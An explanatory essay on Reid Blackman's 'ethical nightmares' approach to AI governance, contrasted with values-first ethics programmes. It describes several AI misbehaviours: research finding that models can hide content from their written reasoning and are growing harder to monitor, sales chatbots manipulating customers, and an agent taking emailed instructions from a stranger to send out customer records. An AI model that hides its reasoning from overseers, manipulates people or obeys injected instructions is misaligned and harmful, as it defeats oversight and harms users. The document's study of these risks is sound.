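# Reid Blackman's "ethical nightmares" framework for AI and other emerging technologies

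## Who is Reid Blackman, and what approach was he reacting against?

The ethical nightmares framework is a method for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. An organization first names the specific disasters its technology could cause, then works out how to prevent them and trains its staff accordingly. Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor who advises companies on AI, proposed the idea in a 2023 essay in Harvard Business Review (HBR). By 2026 he had turned it into a book, *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*. For years before that, he had taught companies to start from values such as fairness. Much of his argument for starting from nightmares is also an argument against that older method, including his own version of it.

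### From philosophy to consulting

Blackman has a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin and was a professor at Colgate University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, according to *Reid Blackman, PhD*, a profile from NACD, an association of company directors. The profile also lists a fireworks wholesaling business and a spell as a flying trapeze instructor. He explained why he left academia in an interview with All Tech Is Human, *Reid Blackman on Ethical Risk and Why We Need Philosophers in Tech*. Colgate was remote, and his wife worked in Manhattan. He had also seen companies attacked online in campaigns such as #DeleteFacebook and heard engineers warn about AI, and he decided there was a market for ethics advice. He founded a consultancy, Virtue, to sell it. In 2026 he told the podcast People Managing People that he had been in the business for eight years, so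 he started in about 2018.

One of Blackman's early clients was a start-up of 17 people, three of them women, whose chief executive feared a lawsuit over sexually explicit comments in the office. Another was Biohax, a Swedish company that implants microchips the size of a grain of rice in people's hands so that they can open doors or pay for the metro. With Blackman's help, Biohax committed to not working with any employer that pressured staff to get chipped, and to letting employees own their chips even if the employer had paid for them. He later urged everyone else to make similarly specific commitments.

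NACD lists Blackman as a founding member of the AI advisory board at the accounting firm EY, a senior advisor to the Deloitte AI Institute, and an adviser to the Canadian government on its federal AI regulations. He has also written a good deal for managers. *Publications*, his own list of his work, includes eleven HBR articles on subjects from ethics committees to blockchain.

He also has a commercial interest in the framework. His training site, The Ethical Nightmare Challenge, sells courses under that trademarked name, and Virtue takes clients through the method. His claim that the older approach to AI ethics has broken down therefore helps him sell an alternative. But he used to sell the older approach and wrote a book defending it, so he is also criticising his own earlier work.

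### Why he talks about risk

Blackman prefers the phrase "ethical risk" because, as he told All Tech Is Human, this framing was "the one most likely to lead to a sale and thus impact". On another podcast, The Road to Accountable AI, he recalled a Starbucks executive warning him, while he was still a professor, that business people don't like the word "ethics". He kept the word and added "risk", which companies already understand and spend money on.

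Blackman is less fond of "responsible AI", the usual corporate alternative. In his experience, companies use the term to cover ethics along with cybersecurity, regulatory compliance and engineering excellence. He finds that the experts involved specialize in those other areas, and ethics stops being discussed.

Blackman has a moral argument for focusing on harm as well as a sales pitch. In a 2023 episode of the podcast Pondering AI, *Practical Ethics with Reid Blackman*, he distinguished "AI for good", which means projects that benefit society, from "AI for not bad", which means avoiding harm. He argued that avoiding harm has to come first because a company can't make up for wronging people by doing good elsewhere. Avoiding harm also belongs in daily product work, whereas good deeds tend to end up with the corporate social responsibility team.

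Blackman's risk framing drew an early objection. His Harvard Business Review article *A Practical Guide to Building Ethical AI* (2020) opens with companies in trouble, such as the health firm Optum, which regulators were investigating over an algorithm that allegedly steered doctors' attention towards white patients and away from sicker Black ones. Stephen Downes replied, in a blog post of the same title, that a company could follow every step and end up with a risk-management framework that had nothing to do with ethics. That seems a fair worry about how companies would use the advice, although Blackman himself counts harm to people as a reason to act in its own right. A firm that takes in only the advice about reputation and lawsuits has no reason to look for harms that nobody will trace back to it.

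### Narrow AI, generative AI and agents

Blackman's later change of mind depends on differences between three kinds of AI.

Narrow AI is machine learning for a single task. The system picks up patterns from past examples and applies them to a new case, as when an employer uses it to score résumés. In its review of Blackman's first book, getAbstract, a service that summarizes business books, gives the example of a system that uses a person's financial history to judge whether to lend to them. If the past examples reflect prejudice, the system's judgements will too.

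Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text, images or other content. One employee might use a chatbot to draft an advertisement while another uses the same one to summarize a contract, and head office might not know about either use.

Blackman told People Managing People that an AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that is connected to other tools and has some autonomy. The tools might include the internet, company databases or other AI systems. By autonomy he means only that the agent chooses the steps toward a goal the user sets. For example, a user might ask an agent to email the company's five top customers about some matter, and the agent would work out which database to search and which software to use.

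A control is any measure that makes a bad outcome less likely or less harmful, such as a test, a human check or a monitor. On Pondering AI, Blackman gave the example of a company that promises never to sell customer data to a third party. If the company also checks, every time, that no such sale is about to happen, that check is a control. In his more recent work he says "resource" instead.

### The values-first approach

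Blackman calls the older method the "standard approach", though "values-first" is more descriptive. He explained on People Managing People how it works, and he has put it into practice for clients.

A company begins with a statement of values, typically fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. By Blackman's account, when somebody asks what it means to be "for fairness", nobody knows, so the company translates each value into procedures. "We are for fairness" becomes a commitment to check for bias at each stage of the AI life cycle, from design to use, and to identify the people the system might discriminate against. Transparency becomes a procedure for telling users that they are dealing with an AI.

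The procedures then go into a company-wide policy, which the board has to approve, often after a year or more. Blackman says staff aren't eager to read a new policy, so somebody has to explain to each department, and to each role within it, what the policy requires.

Finally, a committee handles the hard cases. As Blackman described it on Pondering AI, ordinary employees need to notice a moral grey area and pass it up to an ethics board or risk committee with members from several departments, but they don't need to resolve it themselves. He thinks the committee should arguably include an ethicist to help the others think the question through, though he concedes that this sounds self-serving.

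He also recommended that, between writing the statement and putting it into practice, a large company compare its standards with its existing people, policies and processes, a step he says most organizations skip. Otherwise, the risk department may first hear of the new programme when it is half built, and halt it. In SAP's *Giving AI a moral compass*, an interview about his first book, he said the chief data officer or chief analytics officer should run the programme, with the chief executive and the board as its advocates.

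This suited narrow AI because people can carry out an instruction like "check for bias at each stage." A known team builds or buys the résumé scorer, for example, for one known purpose, and its output is a number. The team can look for past discrimination in the training data, compare scores for men and women before launch, and repeat the comparison once the tool is in use.

### *Ethical Machines* and the empty ethics statement

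Blackman gives the fullest account of his version in *Ethical Machines* (Harvard Business Review Press, 2022). Andrei Rogobete reviewed the book for the Centre for Enterprise, Markets & Ethics (CEME), and his summary centres on a distinction between Structure and Content. Structure is the policies, processes and individual responsibilities a company uses to catch ethical risks, and Content is the risks themselves. Blackman argued that managers know how to build Structure but are building it around something they find "squishy, fuzzy, and subjective".

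The first chapter argues that ethical views can be right or wrong. On the podcast Pondering AI, Blackman made the point with a murder trial. Jurors may have good reasons to disagree about whether the butler did it, but he either did or didn't. Blackman thinks disagreement about ethics likewise shows only that the answer is hard to find. Plenty of philosophers would dispute that, but his practical advice only requires a company to agree on some things it won't do.

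Chapters two to four of the book cover bias, explainability (whether anyone can say how a system got from input to output) and privacy. The last three deal with governance, covering the ethics statement, the company-wide programme and the development team's work. Before the book was published, Blackman told ZDNET in *What AI developers need to know about artificial intelligence ethics* that applying moral theories to AI work was "a terrible way to build ethically sound AI". He wanted development teams to ask whom they might wrong, which is a broader question than whom they might harm because it includes violated rights and broken obligations.

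He was already scathing about value statements. On Pondering AI he called the usual ones "useless" and said they are similar from company to company because they are so vague that no one could object. The Ku Klux Klan, he said, would happily sign a paper declaring itself in favour of fairness, and disagreement starts only when someone asks what fairness is.

His remedy in those years was a better values statement, in which each value comes with guardrails, or things the company will always or never do because it holds that value. Five values with five guardrails each would give a company 25 concrete commitments. For example, "we will never sell your data to a third party" turns the vague "we value your privacy" into a promise the company can visibly break.

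The book already contains an early version of the nightmares idea. According to getAbstract, it advises companies to articulate their values by thinking about their ethical worst cases. For instance, a social media platform that hopes to connect people should consider that its users might spread disinformation. On Pondering AI, Blackman described the 25 guardrails as what keeps a company from its ethical, reputational and legal nightmares. At that stage he used worst cases to help companies write better value statements, but the later framework starts with the worst cases and drops the statements.

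Reviewers had doubts that also bear on the later framework. Rogobete thought some business readers would question whether looking for what is morally wrong can clarify a firm's position when its own people disagree about what counts as wrong. In *Book Report*, a January 2023 review, Emily Gorcenski agreed with Blackman about the "fluffy nothingness" of corporate ethics statements and credited the book with constructive guidance, but she criticized its treatment of enforcement. She argued that ethical codes have to stop people from doing things, which sometimes means giving up a great deal of money, and she found Blackman, a consultant with high-paying clients (as she says she is), unwilling to address this.

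Blackman has a partial answer. In the book, he recommends financial incentives for employees who take AI ethics seriously. On Pondering AI, he said that self-regulation alone would not protect society from the worst of AI, and he called for regulation with penalties that hurt. But governments would enforce that regulation. Within a company, leaders still decide how much force the programme has, as Blackman more or less concedes in the book when he writes that no such programme is viable without ownership from the top.

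### "Reasonable for narrow AI"

By 2025 Blackman had concluded that better statements were not enough. In *Organizations Aren't Ready for the Risks of Agentic AI*, an HBR article, he argued that current risk frameworks mainly address narrow AI (Blackman, 2025). He also claimed that most companies had not scaled up their oversight as the technology changed, according to IDM's trade-press report on the article, *Companies Unprepared for Surge in Autonomous AI Systems*. His evidence is his experience with Fortune 500 clients, not a survey.

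Agents can't have been the original reason for the change, however. Blackman says he had no idea they were coming until February 2024, and he was already working on the nightmares essay in early 2023. His impatience with vague values came first. Agents later gave him an objection to the procedures, which were the part of the older method that was supposed to make those values specific.

He illustrated it on People Managing People with a policy that contains 20 procedures. For a particular agent, perhaps ten are exactly right and ten are irrelevant, while another ten that matter a great deal are missing because they depend on which tools the agent can reach and what it has permission to decide. The numbers are invented, but the problem is plausible. Under the older approach, an ethics committee can catch what the list misses while a company has only a handful of systems to review, but this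 works much less well once employees in every department are building their own agents.

In the same interview, Blackman said readers of his first book are welcome to use "the fourth and seventh chapter" as kindling. He seems to have been counting from memory, since chapter four is about privacy and chapters five to seven cover governance. He doesn't regret writing those chapters. He said the approach was "reasonable for narrow AI" but "it's just not built for the agentic world."

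## What is an ethical nightmare, and why start there instead of with values?

Shortly before the 2023 essay came out, Blackman said on Pondering AI that its working titles included "Tell Me Your Ethical Nightmares" and "Corporations Need To Stop Being Afraid To Say The Word Ethics". He thought executives who shy away from the word "ethics" could handle the phrase "ethical nightmares", because they already know what one looks like.

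### The argument of the 2023 essay

According to *The Ethical Maze of Modern Technology*, Chuck Gallagher's summary for business readers, Blackman's essay begins with Facebook's rapid growth. It then turns to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of users, and to Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health. The products had spread long before anyone understood the damage. Blackman saw ChatGPT spreading in the same way, and expected quantum computing, blockchain and virtual reality to follow.

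NAB Amplify, a site for the broadcasting industry, lists Blackman's ethical nightmares. A company might discriminate against tens of thousands of people, trick people into giving up all their money, misrepresent the truth in ways that distort democracy, or systematically violate people's privacy.

His quantum example is about explaining what AI models do. Many machine-learning models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can say why they make the predictions they do, so data scientists rely on simplified accounts of them. Blackman argues that a quantum computer could process trillions of data points, and that any account simple enough for a person to follow would then distort what the model does. People would have to decide whether to keep trusting the machine because it had been reliable so far, even when it started acting strangely. This is the most speculative of his examples, because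 loading large amounts of ordinary data into a quantum computer is a known bottleneck. Black boxes are also already a problem without quantum computers.

Another of Blackman's examples is blockchain, a shared digital record that is very hard to alter once written. He asks who decides what goes on it, who monitors it, how participants divide voting rights, and what happens when someone finds an error in the code. If the people running it get this wrong, users could lose their savings or have private information exposed. Fraudsters could also exploit false information about who owns what.

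He then argues that the hard questions are "ethical, qualitative ones" rather than technical. His examples include whether it is acceptable to use a black-box model at all, and whether a chatbot is manipulating its users unacceptably. An engineer can measure how often a model is wrong, but that doesn't determine whether a hospital should rely on it when no one can explain its answers. Blackman concludes that business leaders, with advice from experts, have to name their worst cases and explain how they will prevent them.

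That conclusion needs another premise, since executives aren't obviously better at ethics than engineers. In Gallagher's summary, the premise is that senior executives have the power to shape how a company builds and uses a technology. This seems right, and it is a reason to hold executives responsible, but it doesn't guarantee that they will judge well.

Blackman said on Pondering AI that he thinks each technology needs its own list of ethical nightmares. Machine learning copies patterns in past data, so discrimination is a likely result. Blockchain spreads data across thousands of computers rather than looking for patterns, which raises questions about who governs it. Virtual reality delivers content, so the worry is what it shows and to whom. He advises against making explainability a permanent category in a company's ethics programme because it would be useless for assessing a blockchain.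 He likens this to "overfitting" the programme to AI.

### What counts as a nightmare

An ethical nightmare is a specific, very bad outcome of an organization's use of a technology, described along with how it could happen. On Pondering AI, Blackman called it an "anti-goal".

In a May 2026 interview, Blackman said that a good nightmare has five features, but he could recall only three: it is very bad, it is instructive about its causes, and it is relevant to the organization. The full list is presumably in chapter five of *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*, which has a section called "What Good Nightmares Look Like", according to the chapter headings he gave in episodes about the book on his podcast, *Ethical Machines*.

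Even three features rule out a lot. "Our AI is biased" describes something bad, but a team couldn't tell from it what to fix. Blackman gave People Managing People a better example, in which a company discovers that its hiring AI has been systematically failing to interview women over 40. To learn more from this example, a team would add a cause. For instance, the system might have learned from ten years of hiring decisions by managers who preferred younger men. The team would then know to check the training data and compare interview rates by age and sex before using the tool.

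By the same standard, the 2023 examples are uneven. The blockchain example includes both a cause (bad governance) and an outcome (lost savings). The unexplainable quantum model is a cause without an outcome. One possible outcome would be a bank refusing thousands of sound borrowers and being unable to find the mistake. Distorted democracy is an outcome, but a company would have to work out how its own product could contribute to it.

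### Three reasons to start with the worst

Blackman has three reasons for preferring nightmares to values, all of which he gave on People Managing People:

1. Nightmares motivate people, whereas procedures bore them.
2. Executives find it easier to specify a disaster than an ideal.
3. They also agree about disasters more readily.

If all three are true, a company that starts with nightmares should reach useful controls sooner and with less arguing than one that starts with values.

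He bases this on what he has seen in boardrooms. When he took executives through procedures for achieving fairness, they found them dull and too technical. When he asks about nightmares, they describe what would go wrong and how angry their investors would be. He says that asking them what fair AI looks like gets "a billion answers, and they're all contradictory". He claims that they disagree much less about nightmares, not that they agree completely.

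He also explains why he took so long to see this. Ethicists are used to describing the good and the right, and risk managers think in procedures, such as collecting no more data than necessary, so neither group tends to list disasters. Aircraft engineers start by looking for the ways a plane could break and then fix them, and Blackman says he felt validated when he noticed this.

The second and third reasons are plausible for extreme cases. But Blackman tends to compare specific nightmares with vague values, which is unfair. He joked that the Ku Klux Klan would sign a statement in favour of fairness, but it would sign one against "mass discrimination" just as readily. The example about women over 40 works because it is specific, and so were the promises he used to recommend, such as never selling customer data. A fair comparison would be between specific nightmares and specific promises,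 where the advantage of nightmares is much less clear. Nightmares might still motivate people better. They also cover more dangers, because a promise about selling data can't help with a danger that nobody had in mind when writing it.

### What research on ethics codes can add

Blackman's case for replacing written values is stronger if they don't reliably change what people do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The rest read that its culture was based on the ACM code, and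 saw a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most based on questions developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11, for students or professionals. In one dilemma, based on the Volkswagen "Dieselgate" scandal, participants could agree to build software that cheats an emissions test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to build it, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

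Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State News (2018) that keeping the code up to date was still admirable, but that they had been "unable to find any effect" on developers' decisions. The experiment was a fairly weak test, though. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment measured only what a detailed code adds to a general reminder. The groups were also small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected, and reading a page before a questionnaire is very different from working under a code for years.

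McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. They modeled their own experiment on one of those two, which tested business students. So the evidence doesn't support the claim that codes are useless, which is how Blackman describes typical corporate value statements.

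A side result is more encouraging for Blackman. Nineteen of the students mentioned afterwards that they recognized the Dieselgate story, and none of them had agreed to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. A remembered scandal is much like a nightmare, with a cause and a victim, and the researchers suggest that showing developers how their decisions connect to real scandals might help. But the students weren't randomly assigned to know about Dieselgate, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews research on programming, also pointed out that the sample was small.

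All these studies tested codes rather than Blackman's nightmare question. To test his claim, researchers would have to give some teams a values statement, others a set of specific promises and others the nightmare question, then compare the problems each group catches.

### Objections and replies

Avoiding nightmares is a low bar. A company could prevent every disaster on its list and still treat people badly in many smaller ways. Blackman accepts the low bar as a starting point. "Priority number one is 'let's not blow everything up'", he says in Thinking on Paper's *Reid Blackman*, an interview about his earlier work. On Pondering AI he described a programme that deals with nightmares in its first phase and the merely "pretty bad" in its second. That order is reasonable, but a company that has just dealt with its nightmares may find the second phase easy to postpone. If people respond to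 urgency, as the case for starting with nightmares assumes, it will be hard to get them to attend to lesser harms.

An AI governance executive at a large financial services company liked the word "nightmares" but asked Blackman whether they could change it, in case staff found it too negative. He replied that a company can't solve a problem it won't name. He also thinks employees are already anxious about AI and will use it more willingly if their employer admits the risks and teaches them what to do. He offers no data for this, and fear could just as easily lead a manager to ban the tool, which Blackman himself considers "a stopgap measure at best". The effect depends largely on how quickly the company moves from discussing what could go wrong to discussing what it can do about it.

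Some companies can absorb the damage from an ethical nightmare. NAB Amplify ended its account of the 2023 essay by asking who would force the heads of the big technology companies to follow its advice. Blackman concedes the point, telling People Managing People "I'm not persuading Zuckerberg", since Meta survived Cambridge Analytica and could pay a $100 million fine out of "couch cushions". The concession is awkward because the essay opens with Facebook as an example. His business case is for companies whose brands couldn't take that kind of damage. For companies like Meta, he relies on regulation, which he told Pondering AI should focus on preventing the nightmares.

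A fourth objection is that Blackman treats ethical, reputational and legal harm as if they were the same. He usually lists them together, and on Pondering AI he said that the ways of going wrong ethically are also ways of damaging a reputation and, in some cases, of breaking the law. These harms often overlap, but a company can also suffer a public backlash for doing the right thing, such as withdrawing a popular product that harms a small number of users. A team that counts the withdrawal as a nightmare because of the headlines puts the brand ahead of those users. Blackman doesn't take up this problem directly in either interview. The closest he comes is his remark to People Managing People that, leaving the business reasons aside, companies ethically shouldn't break things that ought not to be broken. A team would need to keep that ethical reason separate from the business reasons when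 they conflict.

### A lender's two percentage points

It is harder to say whether the following invented case is an ethical nightmare. A lender's model approves 70% of applicants from one group and 68% from another. Across 500,000 applications from the second group, that gap means 10,000 more refusals than at the first group's rate.

A 2% gap across 500,000 people amounts to 10,000 people, which certainly sounds like an ethical nightmare. This favours Blackman's method, because a team asked about disasters has a reason to do that multiplication, while a team checking its bias statistics might decide that the gap was small and move on.

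But suppose the model sorts applicants into two bands by their likelihood of repaying. It approves 90% of people in the safer band and 40% in the riskier one, whichever group they belong to. In the first group, 60% of applicants are in the safer band, and in the second, 56%. The approval rates then come out at exactly 70% and 68%:

- First group: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 40% = 70%
- Second group: 0.56 × 90% + 0.44 × 40% = 68%

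If fairness means treating people with the same repayment prospects alike, the lender has done nothing wrong, provided the bands are accurate. If it means approving both groups at the same rate, the lender has wrongly refused 10,000 people. It could close the gap by relaxing its standards for the second group, but then it would treat applicants in the same band differently. Someone could also object that fewer people in the second group look safe because of past discrimination in jobs and housing, and that the model passes that injustice on.

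The lender can't decide whether this is a nightmare without deciding at least some of that. It could avoid the question by defining the nightmare as the bad headline, but then it would be managing its reputation rather than its conduct. So the lender still has to argue about fairness, and automated systems produce many cases like this one. Blackman could fairly reply that he promised only less disagreement, and that the lender needs a view about this gap, not a complete theory of justice. I think that's about right for the lender, but it makes his approach less different from starting with values than he suggests.

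### Which nightmares belong to a company?

The nightmares in the 2023 essay included distorted democracy, and one of the essay's questions for leaders was whether a product might erode confidence in democracy "when used or abused at scale". On Pondering AI, Blackman said that organizations needed to avoid nightmares for society as well as for themselves.

By May 2026 he was drawing the boundary more narrowly. He said his own greatest fear was the collapse of shared information, in which people no longer have a common set of facts to argue from, but he didn't think this was a relevant nightmare for an e-commerce company. In Stern Strategy Group's podcast episode *Reid Blackman Explains the Importance of Evaluating Ethical AI*, he and the host had already discussed a similar distinction between AI's effects on society and the effects business leaders should think about.

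The two positions are compatible if "relevant" means that the company could plausibly cause the harm. A social media platform should then worry about harming democracy, but an online shoe shop need not. This makes the exercise manageable, since a shoe shop that listed the collapse of public knowledge among its risks would probably not know how to act on it.

The framework has trouble with harm that builds up from many small contributions. Suppose a thousand online shops fill their pages with AI-written reviews that customers can't distinguish from real ones. No single shop has destroyed shared information, and each one's part is negligible. A good team might still catch the problem under a narrower heading, such as deceiving its customers. But that heading might not apply if every shop labelled the reviews as AI-written and still flooded the web with them.

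Blackman leaves at least some of this to governments. One question in the 2023 essay was whether a given problem is the responsibility of the organization, the user or the government. On Pondering AI he argued that the state's minimum job is to protect people's access to the basic goods of life, and that it may regulate any technology that threatens them. In the same interview he said the chances were "slim to none" that the US Congress would understand AI well enough to start regulating it within a few years. He expected a patchwork of state laws to provide some of the regulation instead.

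Blackman has discussed the largest possible harm, an AI catastrophe, on his podcast. PodcastAI, a podcast directory, lists a May 2025 episode called "Should We Ignore Claims about AI's Existential Threat?" In another episode, *Existentialist Risk*, he interviewed the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen. They argue that no one can guarantee that an artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI with human-level abilities across the board) will share human values, because anything that intelligent would also be free to reject the values it was given. Blackman doesn't endorse this view in his description of the episode, and he doesn't say in his interviews with Pondering AI and People Managing People how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is. Under his relevance test, a company building the most advanced models would have to consider one, but a retailer using those models to answer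 customer emails would not.

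## Which nightmares does Blackman see in generative AI and AI agents?

Blackman told People Managing People about a legal executive at a Fortune 500 consumer-goods company who said of generative AI that her company wasn't on fire, but it felt as if everybody was holding a flamethrower. Leaders know that chatbots can invent facts or violate people's privacy, and they can't predict how every employee will use them.

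Blackman had written about this worry in "Generative AI-nxiety", a 2023 HBR article. *Feeling anxious about A.I.?* (Estrada, 2023), which covered the article for Fortune on August 24, listed four risks that Blackman considered unique to generative AI and common across industries: hallucination, the deliberation problem, the sleazy salesperson problem and shared responsibility. He had not yet given up on the values-first approach. He told Estrada that his programmes ran from "high-level statements" through policies and procedures to metrics, such as how many of a company's models had caused discriminatory outcomes.

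### Hallucination and automation bias

A chatbot hallucinates when it produces an answer that sounds plausible but is false or irrelevant to the question. Language models learn which words tend to follow others, and an invented court case can fit the pattern of a legal brief as well as a real one. Blackman mentions law firms and Big Four accounting firms that made the news for client work containing invented material. In 2023 he proposed due diligence, monitoring and human intervention as remedies. For example, a law firm might test a tool before buying it and have a lawyer look up every case it cites.

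Models now differ widely in how often they make things up. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health and business. They work for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't correct, not among all responses. Responses that weren't correct also include partial answers and refusals.

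In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51% on its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the September figure is only roughly comparable with the other two.

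Suppose two models each answer 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly. If the first had a rate of 4% and the second a rate of 51%, they would give 16 and 204 wrong answers, respectively, to the remaining 400. But a low rate doesn't guarantee few mistakes. A model that answered only 100 questions correctly and had a rate of 11% would make 99 mistakes, while one that answered 900 correctly and had a rate of 51% would make 51. The test measures recall, so a law firm also can't use it to determine how often a tool will misreport a newly uploaded contract.

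Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a computer's output over their own judgement. Blackman wants companies to teach all their employees about it, and he says he has to resist it himself. The bias makes hallucination more dangerous because the main safeguard is a person checking the output, and someone who trusts the computer checks less.

Better models could make this worse. Imagine that a chatbot gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its wary users catch 95% of the mistakes, so 10 get through. A new version gets only 20 wrong, but by then the users have stopped checking, and all 20 get through.

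### Does a chatbot have reasons?

Blackman argues that generative AI just predicts the next word and doesn't deliberate or decide anything, which he calls the "deliberation problem." As a result, when a user asks for the reasons behind an answer, the AI may make up some that look genuine.

For example, a manager might ask a chatbot to choose between two suppliers. It picks one and cites that supplier's better delivery record. The record may be real but have had no influence on the choice. The chatbot might have picked whichever supplier the manager mentioned first. Blackman's remedies are the same as for hallucination, but checking the facts isn't enough, and someone also has to compare the suppliers without relying on the chatbot's explanation.

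"It only predicts the next word" describes language models less well now than it did in 2023. They still produce text one piece at a time, but many now write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Some can also solve hard problems without doing so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested this with mathematics problems and published the results in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that the institute estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Earlier models had only solved problems that would take up to about six minutes.

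A system that can do this is working something out, in any ordinary sense of the phrase. The manager choosing a supplier needs to know whether the reasons on her screen are the ones that produced the answer. She doesn't need to settle the harder philosophical question of whether the system deliberates as a person does.

On that point, Blackman's warning has held up better than his explanation for it. If a model can do so much without writing anything down, its written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

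The institute's researchers also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how common the behaviour is in ordinary use, without such instructions.

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written steps when the underlying model is better at predicting text. Better next-word prediction therefore seems to produce more reasoning that nobody can read, although Blackman treated next-word prediction as a reason to doubt that models were reasoning at all. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring models as the models become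 more intelligent.

### The sleazy salesperson

A company might build a sales chatbot that is very good at manipulating people, and lose its customers' trust as a result. The manipulation can be unintentional. If the company judges the chatbot only by sales, its developers will tend to keep whatever wording sells, which might include frightening an elderly customer into buying insurance she doesn't need. Estrada's article gives no specific remedy. One possible control would be to set rules about what the chatbot may claim and to review its conversations and the complaints about it, as well as its sales.

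In 2023 this was mostly a prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and had three weeks' notice. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

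The donation experiment is closer to Blackman's example. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

None of this shows that AI was manipulating anyone. In the donation experiment, the researchers had told it to give people concrete facts about what their money would achieve, as an honest fundraiser would. But the opinion experiments give some support to Blackman's worry. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were inaccurate. A chatbot that hallucinates about a product could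 therefore sell it quite effectively even if nobody told it to lie.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. That's reassuring about politics but less so about sales, since a customer may sign a contract before the effect fades.

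When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as a debater's, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A company could use the same limits as a control on its sales chatbot, although it would probably make fewer sales. The participants were paid volunteers spending a small bonus, however, and customers may be harder to persuade to spend their own money.

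### Shared responsibility

Only a few companies build the large generative models. Most others buy access to one and may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. An insurer might fine-tune a model on its old letters and end up with a chatbot that tells customers their policies cover flooding when they don't. The developer can say it never tested the model on flood insurance, and the insurer can say it can't inspect how the developer built the model.

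As a control, Blackman recommends that the company do a feasibility analysis when it chooses and fine-tunes a model, including benchmarks for what counts as "sufficiently safe for deployment". The hallucination figures matter here because an insurer that picks a model known to guess rather than decline to answer can't put all the blame on the developer.

Companies also face much the same risk when they buy narrow AI from vendors. The host of People Managing People brought up lawsuits involving Workday and Eightfold, which sell hiring software, and asked whether employers take on liability just by adopting such tools. But generative AI is a general-purpose product, so its developer can't test every use that customers will find for it.

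### What agents add

Blackman helped the company with the flamethrowers rewrite its AI policy, and he thought the result was probably the most robust policy any of his clients had passed. But while he was still helping staff put it into practice, AI agents arrived and made it out of date.

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can take actions. A chatbot that hallucinates a refund policy misleads whoever reads the answer, while an agent that makes the same mistake might pay the refunds. The potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

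Blackman worries about cascading failures, in which a fault in one part of a system spreads to others. For example, if a forecasting tool misplaces a decimal point, a purchasing agent may order ten times too much stock. A pricing agent may then cut prices in response to the surplus, and a marketing agent may email every customer about the sale. Each agent would have responded sensibly to the information it received.

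An AI agent can be reliable at each step and still often fail at a long task. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

Blackman traces other risks to the particular mix of tools, data and permissions that an agent has, even when none of the parts is faulty. An agent that only reads incoming email is fairly harmless, and so is one that only looks up customer records. But if a single agent can do both and also send email, a stranger could email it instructions to send back the records. A company that tested each tool separately would miss this risk.

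Agents also make decisions, as Blackman says, "at a scale and speed that humans could never match", and may do so across dozens of pieces of software. If an agent wrongly approves 1,000 payments an hour and no one notices until the afternoon, the company may already have several thousand payments to recover.

### When people can't check everything

In a June 2025 HBR article on agents, Blackman described five stages of complexity. They range from basic predictive tools to what he calls "multi-model multi-agentic AI", in which many agents interact within and between organizations, as IDM reported. He wrote that he had yet to find an organization with the resources or trained people to handle even the second stage. He advises companies to assess honestly which stage they have reached and to build the abilities they need before moving on.

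That's sensible advice for a company that decides centrally what to adopt, but it's harder to apply where employees build their own agents. One department could be running a résumé scorer well while somebody in another is connecting an agent to a supplier's system, so the firm would have no single stage to assess.

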